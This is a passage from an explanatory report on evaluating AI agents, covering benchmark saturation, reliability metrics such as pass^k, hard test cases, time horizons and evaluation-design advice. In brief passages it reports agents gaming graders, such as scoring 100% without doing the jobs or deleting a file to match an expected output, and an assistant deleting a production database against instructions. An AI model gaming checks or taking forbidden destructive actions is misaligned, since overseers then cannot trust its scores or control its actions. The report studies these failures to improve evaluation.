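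A test with many tasks of different difficulty shows the difference between the same two models more clearly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real systems, grouped by how hard the company expects them to be. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). That is a large improvement, and the 140 challenges Astra did not solve leave room to measure further progress.

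### Tests meant to rule out a dangerous ability

When a benchmark for comparing models saturates, people can switch to another. Saturation does more harm when a developer or government uses a test to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. For example, if a model fails a test that is easier than attacking a well-defended real network, they can argue that the model can't attack such a network. For this purpose, a score of zero is useful even if every model gets it.

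Once a model passes, evaluators can no longer make that argument, but the pass doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. Zero Energy had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. AISI also ran the models with their safeguards off. A real company might detect and stop the same attack. Evaluators know that the model can do at least this much, but they can no longer use the test to set an upper limit on its abilities.

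OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-6 Astra. Its safety policy rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when told only the goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. Before Astra's release, it said preliminary results were so strong that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. A developer in this position can either treat the model as dangerous, and possibly hold back a harmless one, or wait for a harder test. The Zero Energy test took five months to build, longer than the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

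Tests that become too easy also make forecasts less reliable. The Decoder describes a chart of AISI's results in which Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 rise sharply above earlier trends, with very wide uncertainty because the two models had saturated the test suite. When a model passes nearly all the tasks, the data give little indication of how much harder a task it could manage.

Making tests harder won't help if the tasks are of the wrong kind. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that its agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. But he thought researchers were still "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so it benefits from both statements, but they are consistent because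 most of the older benchmarks consisted of staged or isolated problems.

### Replacing, repairing and keeping old tasks

The simplest response to saturation is to write new tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, which leaves plenty of room for higher scores. The drop may overstate how much harder the new flaws are, because the model may have seen some of the old ones in training.

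Terminal-Bench's makers now revise it continuously. Version 4.0, released in August 2026, cut the set from 74 tasks to 66. The makers removed two tasks because they were saturated, two because models refused them, two because solutions were public, and two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems. They count a task as saturated only when every model in the latest generation of every family solves it five times out of five, so dropping it does not change how those models rank. They also fixed 19 tasks by their own count, or 20 by Snorkel AI's.

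They also recalibrated the machines, using the method from Anthropic's study of infrastructure noise. They ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than usual, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach.

These changes moved the scores more than the pruning did. Snorkel AI lists the same model, Claude Opus 5, at 42.7% on version 3.0 and 53.9% on version 4.0, so the 11-point rise does not show progress by the model. If the model had solved both saturated tasks and failed the other six removed tasks, pruning would have raised its score by only about two points. Most of the rise must therefore come from the repairs, the looser limits or differences in how the two runs were set up.

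Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show whether old scores are still valid. When the first number changes, old results no longer count and everyone must run the tasks again. When the second changes, only the grading is different, so the makers can regrade saved results. A change in the third leaves old scores valid. Continuous revision keeps a benchmark useful but interrupts its record of scores over time, and rerunning agents is expensive. One full run of Claude Opus 5.5, which leads version 4.0 with 64.8%, cost about $4,700.

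A company can still use tasks that have become too easy. Anthropic distinguishes capability evaluations, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression evaluations, which should stay near 100% and reveal when an update has broken something. Once an agent does well on capability tasks, they can "graduate" to the regression evaluation. The shop could stop using Dana's cancellation to choose between agents and instead run it after every change to its prompt or policy.

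### Making tests hard on purpose

Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, advises benchmark makers to aim for low scores at launch. There is a good case for this, since scores that start at 10% take longer to reach the ceiling than scores that start at 70%, so the benchmark stays useful for longer. *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, a 2026 essay by the blogger shash42, quotes the advice and disputes it. The disagreement is mostly about how makers get the score down.

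A quick way to make a test harder is adversarial filtering. The test makers run a strong model on a pool of candidate tasks and keep only those it fails. Bowman and Dahl object that this rewards models for being different instead of better. The test no longer includes the tasks that the filtering model passed, so a new model can fail many of those without lowering its score, and can top the leaderboard by making different mistakes from the filtering model's. The filter also removes tasks that test skills the filtering model already had, even if those skills are essential to the ability being tested.

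The essay also argues that some apparent progress could be due to chance. Suppose a model solves 70% of the candidate tasks, and the benchmark's makers keep only the 30% it got wrong. The model therefore scores 0% at launch. If a new model is no better but its errors are unrelated to the old one's, it will score 70%, and the public will see a spectacular advance. The essay accepts that errors are related in practice, because some tasks are harder for every model, but even a weaker effect would exaggerate progress.

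The old model can also appear to improve. In Miller's example, a model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100% across tasks. If the test's makers drop every task it solves in one attempt and then run it again, it will score about 33% on the remaining tasks. They can avoid this by running the model several times before filtering and reporting its score from a fresh run.

Selecting tasks that models repeatedly fail also selects broken tasks, which models fail most reliably. If 5% of the pool is broken and a model solves 90% of the sound tasks, about a third of its failures will be on broken tasks, as in the earlier example of wrong answer keys. These tasks all pass the filter, so they lower the launch score and make the test look harder than it is. Anthropic's advice to inspect any task that a strong model never passes is therefore most important for test makers who want low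 scores.

The essay recommends that benchmark makers ask what would maximise the score later, rather than try to minimise it at launch. They should imagine a model trained on many similar tasks until it scores 90%, and ask what that model still couldn't do. They can also test this by training a small model on the benchmark or asking a coding agent to look for exploits. The essay reports that it's possible to answer at least half of MMMU-Pro without seeing the images, despite its makers' filtering.

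PostTrainBench shows how a demanding test can reward something unintended. It gives an agent ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a small language model, and people read the score as a measure of progress towards AI that improves itself. With so little compute, the most promising strategy is to find a stronger model's written reasoning online and train the small model to imitate it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, the two best models when the essay appeared, did this in most runs. This method doesn't help a developer whose model is the strongest, because there is no better model to imitate.

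Hard tests can still be useful, and according to the essay, closing shortcuts early makes a benchmark last longer. But makers who filter tasks should know what makes the remaining ones harder, and whether those tasks test the ability they want to measure. If the shop's agents fail mainly when a customer has three problems at once, a test made of such customers is usefully hard. A test that agents fail because the order numbers are blurred in a scanned receipt instead measures how well they read scans, which they don't need to do when real customers type the numbers in.

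## Hard cases and repeated trials: judging an agent's reliability

A single success on a hard test proves that an agent can do the task. The online shop also needs to know whether its agent is reliable, meaning that it will do ordinary work every time, even when a customer words a request oddly or a tool stops responding. An agent that cancels the right order for Dana in six out of eight attempts has the ability, but it isn't reliable enough to deal with customers unsupervised.

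### Pass@k and pass^k

Pass^k requires an agent to succeed in all k attempts at a task. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts, averaged over tasks.

An agent's chance of succeeding at least once and its chance of succeeding every time are equal for a single attempt, but with more attempts the first rises and the second falls. If an agent has a 75% chance of success on each attempt and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding every time is about 42% (0.75³) for three attempts and about 10% (0.75⁸) for eight. Its chance of succeeding at least once is about 98% for three attempts and almost 100% for eight.

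Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents whose users need consistency. A programmer can ask for five versions of a function and keep the one that works. An attacker probing a network also needs only one success, so pass@k suits many tests of dangerous abilities. Dana and the next customer with the same problem each get only one conversation, so pass^k suits the agent that serves them.

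To estimate either measure, an evaluator runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. Yao and colleagues give these formulas for one task, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The formula for pass^k gives the share of possible groups of k trials that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in 8 trials out of 10, there are 120 possible groups of three trials and 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is about 47%. Cubing the observed 80% success rate gives 51%, but this method overestimates reliability on average, because a lucky set of trials raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

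### Two agents with the same average

Suppose the shop compares two agents. The erratic agent has a 75% chance of succeeding on every task. The steady agent always succeeds on three-quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest.

| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 75% | 75% |
| pass^3 | 42% | 75% |
| pass^8 | 10% | 75% |
| pass@8 | Almost 100% | 75% |

The shop can find out which requests the steady agent fails on and send those to human staff. It can't do this with the erratic agent, because any request may go wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about debugging, which is that engineers can fix a consistent set of failures but not failures that change from run to run.

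These two agents are the extremes. If the average success rate is m, pass^k must be between mᵏ and m. With an average of 75%, pass^8 can be anywhere from 10% to 75%, but with an average of 99%, it is at least 92%. A very high average therefore limits how unreliable an agent can be over a few attempts, but the limit is much weaker over the thousand requests that the shop may handle in a day.

Real agents fall in between. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on one attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have been steady on some tasks and erratic on others. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts a later version of τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by pass@1 to separate consistency from the overall success rate. Over eight attempts, the ratio is 1 for the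 steady agent, 0.13 for the erratic one and about 0.4 for GPT-4o.

Newer agents are inconsistent too, at least on harder work. When Sediqin and colleagues ran each task in Agents' Last Exam five times, the results varied between pass, partial credit and fail on 18% to 46% of tasks, depending on the agent.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) shows why both measures are useful. It tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks in which the right decision may be to go ahead, to divert or to stop. GLM-5.3-Flash got 54% of the 48 "go" tasks right at least once in three attempts, but only 31% right every time, which is a problem of reliability. It scored zero on both measures on the 18 "divert" tasks, so there it lacked the ability. Eleven of the 13 agents never got a "divert" task right in all three attempts, and the best, GPT-5.6 Luna, did so on only two of the 18. On the "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra's two scores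 were equal, so it got each task either right every time or wrong every time.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that pass^k is still an average over tasks. If an update makes ten tasks reliable and ten others unreliable, pass^k stays the same, even though some customers' requests that used to work now fail. The paper therefore runs each task repeatedly before and after a change and uses paired statistical tests to find individual tasks that got better or worse.

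### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose the shop wants to claim that its agent fails less than 1% of the time. If the true failure rate is f and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f shows that after n trials with no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

A 1% claim therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure, and a 0.1% claim needs about 3,000. A perfect score on the shop's 50 tasks supports only a claim of 6%, which could mean 60 failures a day if the shop handles a thousand requests. The evaluator can still make the claim after a failure or two, but needs more trials:

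| Failures seen | Trials needed to show less than 1% | Trials needed to show less than 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

A rule that allows no failures rejects many agents that are good enough. An agent that fails once in 200 attempts, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance, it would have to fail no more than about once in 1,300 attempts. A team can avoid some of these rejections by allowing a failure or two and running more trials, but it has to choose the rule in advance. If it keeps adding trials until the agent passes, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

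The trials must also match the claim. Three hundred successes on Dana's task show that the agent can be trusted with that task. Ten successes on each of 30 tasks also make 300 trials, but they show little about other customers, because every trial of a task uses the same request and database. For estimating what share of request types the agent would fail on, the sample size is 30, and the upper bound is about 10%.

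Grading errors matter more in judging an agent's reliability than in almost any other use of an evaluation. If a grader wrongly rejects 1% of correct work, a perfect agent has only a 5% chance of passing 300 trials in a row.

### Platinum benchmarks

Most benchmarks contain too many faulty questions to support claims about reliability. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that once models score 90% to 95%, researchers assume the remaining errors come from bad questions and move to harder tests without checking how many are real mistakes by the model.

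To find out, the researchers took questions from 15 older benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, tables, reading, common sense and images. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected by hand any that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. They call the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks because a perfect score on them should be possible.

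Cleaning the data cut the average number of errors per model on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, from 18.8 to 4.3, so bad questions had caused 77% of the apparent failures. It removed only 10% of the errors on Winograd, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to. One Winograd sentence describes someone who stirred coffee with a pen and regretted it because "it got full of ink". Several leading models of the time, including o3-mini, answered that "it" referred to the pen rather than the coffee.

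Almost every model made mistakes on almost every set, apart from the simplest arithmetic. OpenAI's o1, at its high reasoning setting, had the lowest average error rate, 0.75%. These results cover models available by early 2025, so they don't show how often today's models fail on such questions.

Vendrow and colleagues define a model's "reliability frontier" as the hardest benchmark on which it makes no errors. A model can meet that standard and still be somewhat unreliable. The simplest arithmetic set has 150 questions, so by the 3/n rule a perfect score is consistent with a failure rate of up to 2%. On its high setting, o1 made no errors on four arithmetic sets with a total of 694 questions, which lowers the bound to about 0.4% for problems of that kind.

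### Designing hard cases

An agent may be reliable on clean, routine requests and fail when something unusual happens. Evaluators can test this by taking a task that the agent already handles and changing one thing. If it passes the original every time and often fails the altered version, they know what caused the failures. Dana's cancellation could produce these hard cases:

| Difficulty | What changes | What the grader should require |
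|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Dana gives no postcode, and two customers share her name | The agent asks before opening either account |
| Conflicting information | Dana says the order hasn't shipped, but the database says it has | The agent explains and leaves the order alone |
| Failing tool | The cancellation tool cancels the order but returns a timeout error | The agent checks the order's status before trying again |
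| Long chain of steps | Dana also wants to change an address and return a lamp | The agent completes all three requests |
| Request to refuse | Dana's brother asks to cancel her order | The agent changes nothing |
| New wording | Dana says "I only want the first pair" | The same result as in the original task |

Whether a task with missing or conflicting information is hard or broken depends on how it is graded. Vendrow and colleagues removed a mathematics question that mentions ten cattle stalls in one sentence and twenty in the next. The question is broken if the answer key requires a number, but it would be a fair hard case if the key gave credit for pointing out the contradiction.

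Tool failures are easy to simulate. Rabanser and colleagues added faults, such as failed logins and errors from other software, with a probability of 20%. In separate runs, they changed the format of the data but not its meaning, for example by writing a flight time of "14:00:00" as "2:00 PM". They then divided the agent's accuracy under these conditions by its normal accuracy.

Long tasks are hard partly because small error rates add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it completes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 61% of fifty-step tasks. Agents that check their work should do better. GPT-4o did worse on τ-bench retail tasks that required more database changes. About a fifth of the failures that Yao and colleagues examined came from completing only part of a request. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that τ-bench's tasks take only minutes, and measures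 how pass^k falls as tasks get longer.

Each request the agent should refuse needs a similar one it should carry out. Otherwise an agent that refuses everything looks perfectly safe, as the empty agent did on τ-bench's refusal tasks.

### Weighting hard cases

Suppose that 90% of the shop's requests are routine and the agent succeeds on 99.5% of them, while 10% are hard and it succeeds on 80% of those. Its overall success rate is:

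0.90 × 99.5% + 0.10 × 80% = 97.55%

The shop's agent fails on only 24 or 25 of a thousand requests, but about 20 of those failures are on hard requests, where it fails one time in five. Raising the success rate on hard requests to 90% would prevent more failures than eliminating every routine error.

A test with the same mix of tasks as real use measures the hard cases poorly. Of 500 tasks, only 50 would be hard, and the margin of error on the 80% success rate for those tasks would be about 11 points either way. With 250 hard tasks and 250 others, the margin falls to about 5 points. The estimate of overall reliability also improves, because the success rate on hard cases was its main source of uncertainty.

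The raw average of the half-and-half test is 89.75%, which doesn't describe any real group of customers. Evaluators should therefore report the two groups separately, then combine the results, weighting each group by its share in real use. Those shares come from the shop's records and may be wrong or out of date. If hard requests rise from 10% to 20% during the Christmas rush, the overall success rate falls to 95.6% even if the agent hasn't changed.

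Evaluations should count serious failures separately from the overall success rate. An agent that deleted a customer's account in one of ten thousand conversations would see its success rate fall by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

### The Princeton study of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, all at Princeton University, studied the reliability of agents by testing 15 models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant that can browse the web and use files. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, cut to 26 tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. They ran every task five times, usually at temperature zero, and repeated the tests with faults added, formats changed and instructions reworded.

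They use twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability, and safety. To measure whether an agent's results repeat, they take its success rate p on each task and average this quantity over tasks:

(2p − 1)²

The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic one 0.25. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the score is useful only alongside a success rate. Consistent failure may partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Using five runs also makes agents look steadier than they are. The erratic agent would score about 0.40 on average instead of 0.25, because it would sometimes succeed or fail five times in a row by luck.

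Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, but the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. All the models often got different results on repeated attempts at the same task.

The overall score may understate the progress a customer would notice. It lowers an agent's rating if the order of its steps or the amount of computing it uses varies between runs, even if the result is right every time. Dana doesn't care about either, though an auditor or the shop's accountant might. Most models also scored near the maximum from the start on the tests with faults and changed formats, which left little room for improvement. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, and suggest that users drop the ones that don't fit their purpose.

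Models varied much more in how they coped with reworded instructions. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers suggest that a τ-bench airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage. On the open web, the same misreading can send an agent on a different search.

After every task in the study, each agent also reported how confident it was that it had succeeded. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning their average confidence was closer to their real success rate. On GAIA, however, they were no better than earlier models at telling their successes from their failures. An agent that reports 80% confidence every time and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the shop can't use those reports to decide which customers to pass to a person.

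Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. GPT-4o judged the violations, and it is much older than many of the models it judged, so it may have missed some.

Vendrow and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion, that more capable models are also more reliable. They count mistakes on simple questions, which fall as accuracy rises, while Rabanser and colleagues try to measure how dependable an agent is separately from how often it succeeds.

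Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate study because current agents don't reach perfect accuracy on realistic work. An agent that always succeeded would be reliable by definition. The limits on pass^k show that repeated trials tell an evaluator less as average accuracy approaches 100%. At an average of 75%, an evaluator learns a great deal from them. At 99.9%, pass^8 must be at least 99.2%, and further trials are mainly useful for finding the rare requests on which the agent still fails.

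### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. The 80% horizon is a stricter measure, the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed 80% of the time.

According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. In a technical note, METR (2026) gives a formula for the horizon at any success rate p, where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve:

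horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortened the horizon by a factor of more than five. These two figures imply a β of about 0.81, and with that value the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds.

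The 30-second figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, which may be wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, and difficulty rose steadily with length only outside that range. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls within that range, so a small change in its ability could change the horizon a lot.

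Newer models have much longer horizons, but the estimates are less certain. In March, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, up from about 5 for Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the interval is wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks and few of them are very long. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities METR tracks are getting harder to measure.

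The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Broken tasks distort a time horizon more when it requires a higher success rate. If 10% of the tasks at some length are impossible, an agent has to solve 56% of the rest to reach 50% overall and 89% to reach 80%, and no agent can reach 95%.

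An 80% horizon also doesn't measure consistency. At that task length, the agent may succeed in four out of five attempts at every task, or it may always succeed on four-fifths of the tasks and always fail the rest. METR's repeated runs could show which is closer to the truth, but the horizon combines them into one success rate.

### Do contrived failures matter?

One fair criticism of hard cases is that an evaluator who is free to invent them will always find a failure. For this reason, Vendrow and colleagues reject "adversarial examples", which researchers create by searching for small changes to a question that make a model fail. These examples generally don't resemble the unusual cases that arise in real use, unless users are trying to trick the model. Choosing items because current models fail them adds bias, which makes the problem worse.

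Weighting resolves part of this objection. If a strange request arrives once in 100,000 conversations, failing it every time lowers the overall success rate by a thousandth of a percentage point. But a shop with a thousand conversations a day would still receive it three or four times a year. A clumsy reply would hardly matter, but if the agent exposes another customer's address, the shop should fix the problem before launch.

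A single odd failure can also be the first sign of a common one. Vendrow and colleagues noticed a model naming the wrong event when a question asked which of two events happened second. When they generated more questions in the same form, three models got over 85% of them wrong, usually by naming the first event. They also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus, got exactly 737, and then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Neither pattern was obvious from an average score, and both appeared without any attempt to trick the models. But each affected only certain models, so a hard case written for one agent may be of little use for testing another.

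There is less evidence that hard-case scores predict failures after launch. Rabanser and colleagues discuss three public incidents, including one in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. They conclude that tests like theirs could have revealed each weakness beforehand, but they matched the incidents to their metrics afterwards and didn't test the original systems. A stronger study would score several agents on hard cases before launch and compare those scores with the failures customers report.

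Contrived cases can also be too easy. Most models scored near the maximum on the Princeton tests with simulated faults, but Rabanser and colleagues warn that these tests cover only some of the changes an agent will face, and leave out new versions of the software it depends on. The shop could compare its hard cases with its support records. If customers often complain about a kind of request that none of the cases covers, an agent can score high on the hard cases and still handle those requests badly.

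## Builders' experience: rules for designing an evaluation

To improve on their 50-task evaluation, the online shop's engineers can use advice published by people who have built evaluations before. Most of that advice is based on experience, and few of those people have tested it.

### Five sets of rules

In 2024, Jason Wei, who created two widely used language-model benchmarks, published a list of seven common mistakes in evaluations. Wei calls an evaluation successful if breakthrough papers use it and researchers trust it. Evaluations that never catch on tend to have too few questions, errors in the answer key, too many metrics, software that takes too much work to run, tasks nobody finds meaningful, unreliable grading or too little difficulty. For example, Wei stopped using Natural Questions, a question-answering test, once GPT-4 was so good that when it disagreed with the answer key,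 the key was more likely to be wrong.

Anthropic's January 2026 guide for teams that build products with agents draws on the experience of the company and its customers. One lesson came from adding web search to Claude. If engineers test only whether a model searches when it should, they may end up with a model that searches for almost everything. Anthropic's team therefore also tested the model on questions it should answer from memory.

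Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* covers tests of dangerous abilities. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) give a longer version in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, written when the company was called Pattern Labs. They say that before writing any tasks, evaluators should identify the decision the results will inform, the threats that matter to it, the abilities those threats depend on, and the level at which those abilities become dangerous. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help software developers attack the power plants or waterworks where they work. The system's general programming skill isn't worth testing here, because the developers already have that skill.

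The other two sets are checklists. Zhu and colleagues list 43 checks on tasks, grading and reporting. They drew these from their own experience, good practice and known faults in existing benchmarks, and related fields such as software testing. Wang and colleagues wrote 30 yes-or-no questions based on past cases in which agents scored points without doing the task.

Only the checklists come with any test results. Zhu and colleagues applied theirs to CVE-Bench, the test of attacks on websites, and found two serious faults. Fixing one removed the 32.5-point inflation described earlier. The other let agents pass one type of attack by contacting a server directly instead of making the website do it, and closing that route lowered success rates by 10 points. This shows that careful people with a checklist can find faults, but not how many they would have found without it. Wang and colleagues tested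 their automated tool, BenchJack, rather than their checklist. Their repair experiment supports one of the checklist's rules, to keep the agent and the grader apart from the start, because later patches often failed where the two shared an environment. Gekker and colleagues leave experimental tests of their advice to future work.

A benchmark can also meet most of a checklist and still have a serious flaw. SWE-Lancer, the benchmark of freelance programming jobs, met eight of Zhu and colleagues' ten checks on tasks. It failed the other two because of a single fault, which let an agent score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

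### Where the builders agree

Nearly all evaluation builders want tasks that somebody needs done. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) collects advice from contributors to Terminal-Bench, who want each task to describe a problem that an experienced practitioner would recognise, in words a practitioner would use. Anthropic suggests starting with what developers already check by hand, then going through the bug tracker and the support queue. By contrast, Gekker and colleagues point out that several evaluations of hacking ability borrowed their tasks from a competition called CSAW, where some puzzles, such as finding a path through a maze, have little to do with security.

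*AgencyBench* (2026) set a stricter standard than Anthropic's rule that two experts should independently reach the same verdict. Twenty experts collected and wrote its 138 tasks, and all four members of a separate panel had to approve each one. If each reviewer independently has a 50% chance of noticing a fault, two reviewers will catch 75% of faults and four will catch 94%. But reviewers who all read the same solution may miss the same mistake, which may be what happened with FrontierMath. Requiring unanimity also tends to exclude work on which good practitioners disagree.

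Builders also recommend a reference solution for each task, but whoever writes it knows things that the agent doesn't. Anthropic describes a Terminal-Bench task that called for a script without specifying where to save it, although the tests checked only one location. A reference solution would pass because its author knows the location. Someone else should therefore solve the task from its description alone, as in the repair of SWE-bench Pro. Tasks can also break after people have solved them. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes 4.7% of the failures it examined to broken tasks, some of which relied on search engines that no longer worked. It recommends replaying a sample of each kind of task before release.

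Nobody disputes that each trial should start from a clean environment, that people should read transcripts, or that someone should attack the grader before release. Anthropic's staff don't trust a score until one of them has read some of the transcripts behind it. Wang and colleagues advise asking, for everything the grader reads, what would happen if the agent controlled it. Gekker and colleagues cite a system that had to make its output match the contents of a file. It deleted the file, output nothing, and got a nearly perfect score.

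This agreement is weaker evidence than five independent discoveries would be, because the builders read one another's work. Gekker and colleagues cite Wei's list, and Wang and colleagues drew on Zhu and colleagues' checklist.

### Where the advice conflicts

Wei wants at least 1,000 examples, but Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures a great start. Wei was thinking of researchers who repeatedly test a model during training and need to see small changes, while Anthropic was thinking of a new agent that changes a lot with each revision. If a revision raises the success rate from 40% to 70%, 50 tasks will usually be enough to show it, but a rise from 80% to 83% would be too small to tell apart from noise. Larger evaluations also cost more, and one run of a thousand tasks would cost around $71,000 at Claude Opus 5.5's cost per task on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

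Tasks taken from failures can't show how often an agent fails, because the requests it handled well are missing. As with filtered benchmarks, the agent may also seem to improve when it hasn't changed. A small set of past failures is good for checking fixes but a poor basis for deciding whether to launch.

Wei couldn't think of a great evaluation that lacked a single headline number. Irregular usually prefers several scores, because whether a model that solves 5% of the tasks is dangerous depends on the threat. Gekker and colleagues describe a hacking benchmark that can report both whether a model completes a whole attack and its share of completed steps. Completing the whole attack matters most if the worry is a model acting alone, while the steps matter more if the worry is a person who needs help with one part of an attack.

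Wei is right that people want one number from a public ranking, but a decision may depend on something that number doesn't show, such as the 38% that an agent scored on τ-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing. Publishing the component scores next to the headline number takes little effort. Partial credit needs more care. Anthropic recommends it because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer, but fails to issue the refund, is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps engineers see progress, but it would mislead a manager deciding whether to launch, because the customer still has no refund.

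Wei noted that hiding a test's questions limits contamination but makes the test harder to use. He liked researcher Chris Manning's suggestion to publish one set of questions, hide another, and look for models that score very differently on the two. This method can detect only large differences. With 500 questions in each set and a model that scores about 80%, the gap has to reach 5 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The two sets must also be equally hard, and the comparison doesn't work if the hidden set has leaked too.

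Public tasks are more useful while a benchmark is new, because outsiders can find its mistakes. Once developers have a reason to aim for a high score, private tasks are safer. The shop doesn't need to publish any tasks, but engineers who tune the agent on some of them shouldn't see the ones used to decide whether to launch it.

The choice of grader depends more on the subject being tested than on the builder's opinions. Anthropic would use a program where possible, a model where a program isn't enough, and people to check the results. But programs can be too rigid. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Anthropic considers this a better solution, though an airline might not want its agent to look for loopholes.

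Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study that measured how closely automated graders of agents' work agreed with people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people agreed with each other at 0.84, while a single model judge reached 0.57, a panel of three models 0.43, and a program that searched the answers for expected text 0.05. In another study Caban cites, three certified psychiatrists hardly agreed when they rated the safety of a model's replies about mental health. Caban concludes that nobody had defined safety precisely enough to measure it. A program is the better grader when success is a definite state, like a cancelled order. Expert judgement is better when quality matters, but the experts first have to agree on what quality means.

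Anthropic and Bercovich both advise grading the result instead of the steps, because agents find valid routes that nobody expected. Anthropic's sample task for a refund agent does require a call to an identity-checking tool, but this is consistent with the advice if evaluators check a step only when the job itself requires it. The shop's agent must find out who the customer is before it cancels anything, but it can look up the two headphone orders in either sequence.

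### How flaws combine

An evaluation may have a moderate fault at every stage. Caban offers a formula for the combined effect:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ measures how well the tasks represent the ability being tested, V₂ how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and V₃ how well the grader's verdicts agree with an independent human standard. Each value is normally between 0 and 1. If an evaluation loses 30% of its validity in the tasks, 20% in the simulation and 25% in the grading, it keeps at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban wouldn't base an important decision on a score if the product were 50% or less, and would redesign the evaluation at 30% or less.

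The simulated user is an easily overlooked source of error. Caban cites a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. An agent's success rate changed by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were more polite than real ones and asked more questions. Tests with them understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

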